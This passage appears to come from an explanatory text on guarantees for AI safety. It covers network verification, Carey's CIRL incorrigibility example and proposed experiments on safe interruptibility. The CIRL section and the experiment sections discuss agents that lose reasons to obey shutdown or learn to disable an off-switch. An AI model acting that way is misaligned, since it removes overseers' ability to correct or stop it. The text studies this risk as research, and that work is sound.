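For every x between 0.8 and 1.2, the term 2x − 1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the left-hand side lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The network moves down at every position in this range, including untested ones.

Katz and colleagues applied a more powerful method, Reluplex, to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 2017. Engineers had computed the system's policy as a large table and then trained 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, to approximate the table. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that some networks had desired properties and to find inputs for which others violated them. Each hidden unit can be on or off, so a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and Reluplex has to rule out most of them without examining them individually.

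| Approach | What it guarantees | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Efficient learning from known features | Mainly theory; suitable features are unavailable for practical tasks |
| Optimal values linear in known features | Nothing in general; some problems need exponentially many samples | The lower bound applies to any algorithm |
| Infinitely wide network | Convergence under further conditions | An exact calculation for a million examples compares about 10¹² pairs |
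| Verification of a trained policy | A stated property for every input in a given region | 300 hidden units per network in 2017 |

Of these, only verification gives a guarantee about a particular trained network. It must be repeated after any further training, and it covers only properties that someone can write as a condition on inputs and outputs. "Never step onto the button" is easy to write this way for a grid, but nobody has such a condition for "never manipulate the operator". A guarantee over a whole episode also needs a correct model of the environment, as shielding does.

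### Checks before relying on a tabular result

Researchers can start by removing a proof's assumptions one at a time and looking for the smallest counterexample, to find which assumption the result depends on. For safe interruptibility, the one-move example in which two states share a value shows that the proof depends on separate table entries.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) applies this kind of test to agents that learn what people value. Such an agent has a reason to obey a shutdown command if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. Carey shows that errors in the agent's model of the reward function can remove this reason. Suppose the agent believes an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and that its operator will stop it in the harmful case. Acting without the operator is worth 0 on average, and letting the operator decide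 is worth 5. If a programming error leaves the harmful case out of the model, the agent expects 10 either way, and a command to stop gives it no reason to obey.

It also matters whether a theorem describes a learner's objective or its convergence. Langlois and Everitt's result about the Bellman optimality equation describes the objective. The proof that Q-learning converges to that equation's solution relies on the learner storing its values in a table.

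Even a result about the objective applies only to the extent that training achieves that objective. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training does achieve it, is false in realistic conditions because of three kinds of error. The network may be unable to represent the solution, the data may be too limited to identify it, or training may fail to find it. The tabular theorem for Q-learning excludes all three, since the table can hold any values, the data are unlimited and the update converges. Maier and colleagues conclude that deviations from the objective are unavoidable, but researchers still need to find out whether the deviations are large enough to matter for a particular safety property.

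The final check is an experiment that could show the result failing. Researchers could train copies of one agent with and without interruptions, raise the interruption rate towards 100%, and test whether the agents disable an off-switch in unfamiliar states. The Pharos results suggest repeating this with images and vectors. The experiment should include a Sarsa version as a control, because theory predicts that it will learn to avoid interruptions. If it doesn't, the experiment is probably too insensitive to show anything about Q-learning.

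Möhn's notebook describes a harsher test, which Joel Lehman suggested, in which a second learner decides when to interrupt the first and earns rewards for making the first behave badly. The second learner searches for the worst pattern of interruptions, so the test doesn't rely on one the researchers chose.

The number of training runs limits what such a test can establish. If one run in 20 produces an agent that disables its off-switch, an experiment with 20 runs has a 36% chance of missing the problem. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 runs.
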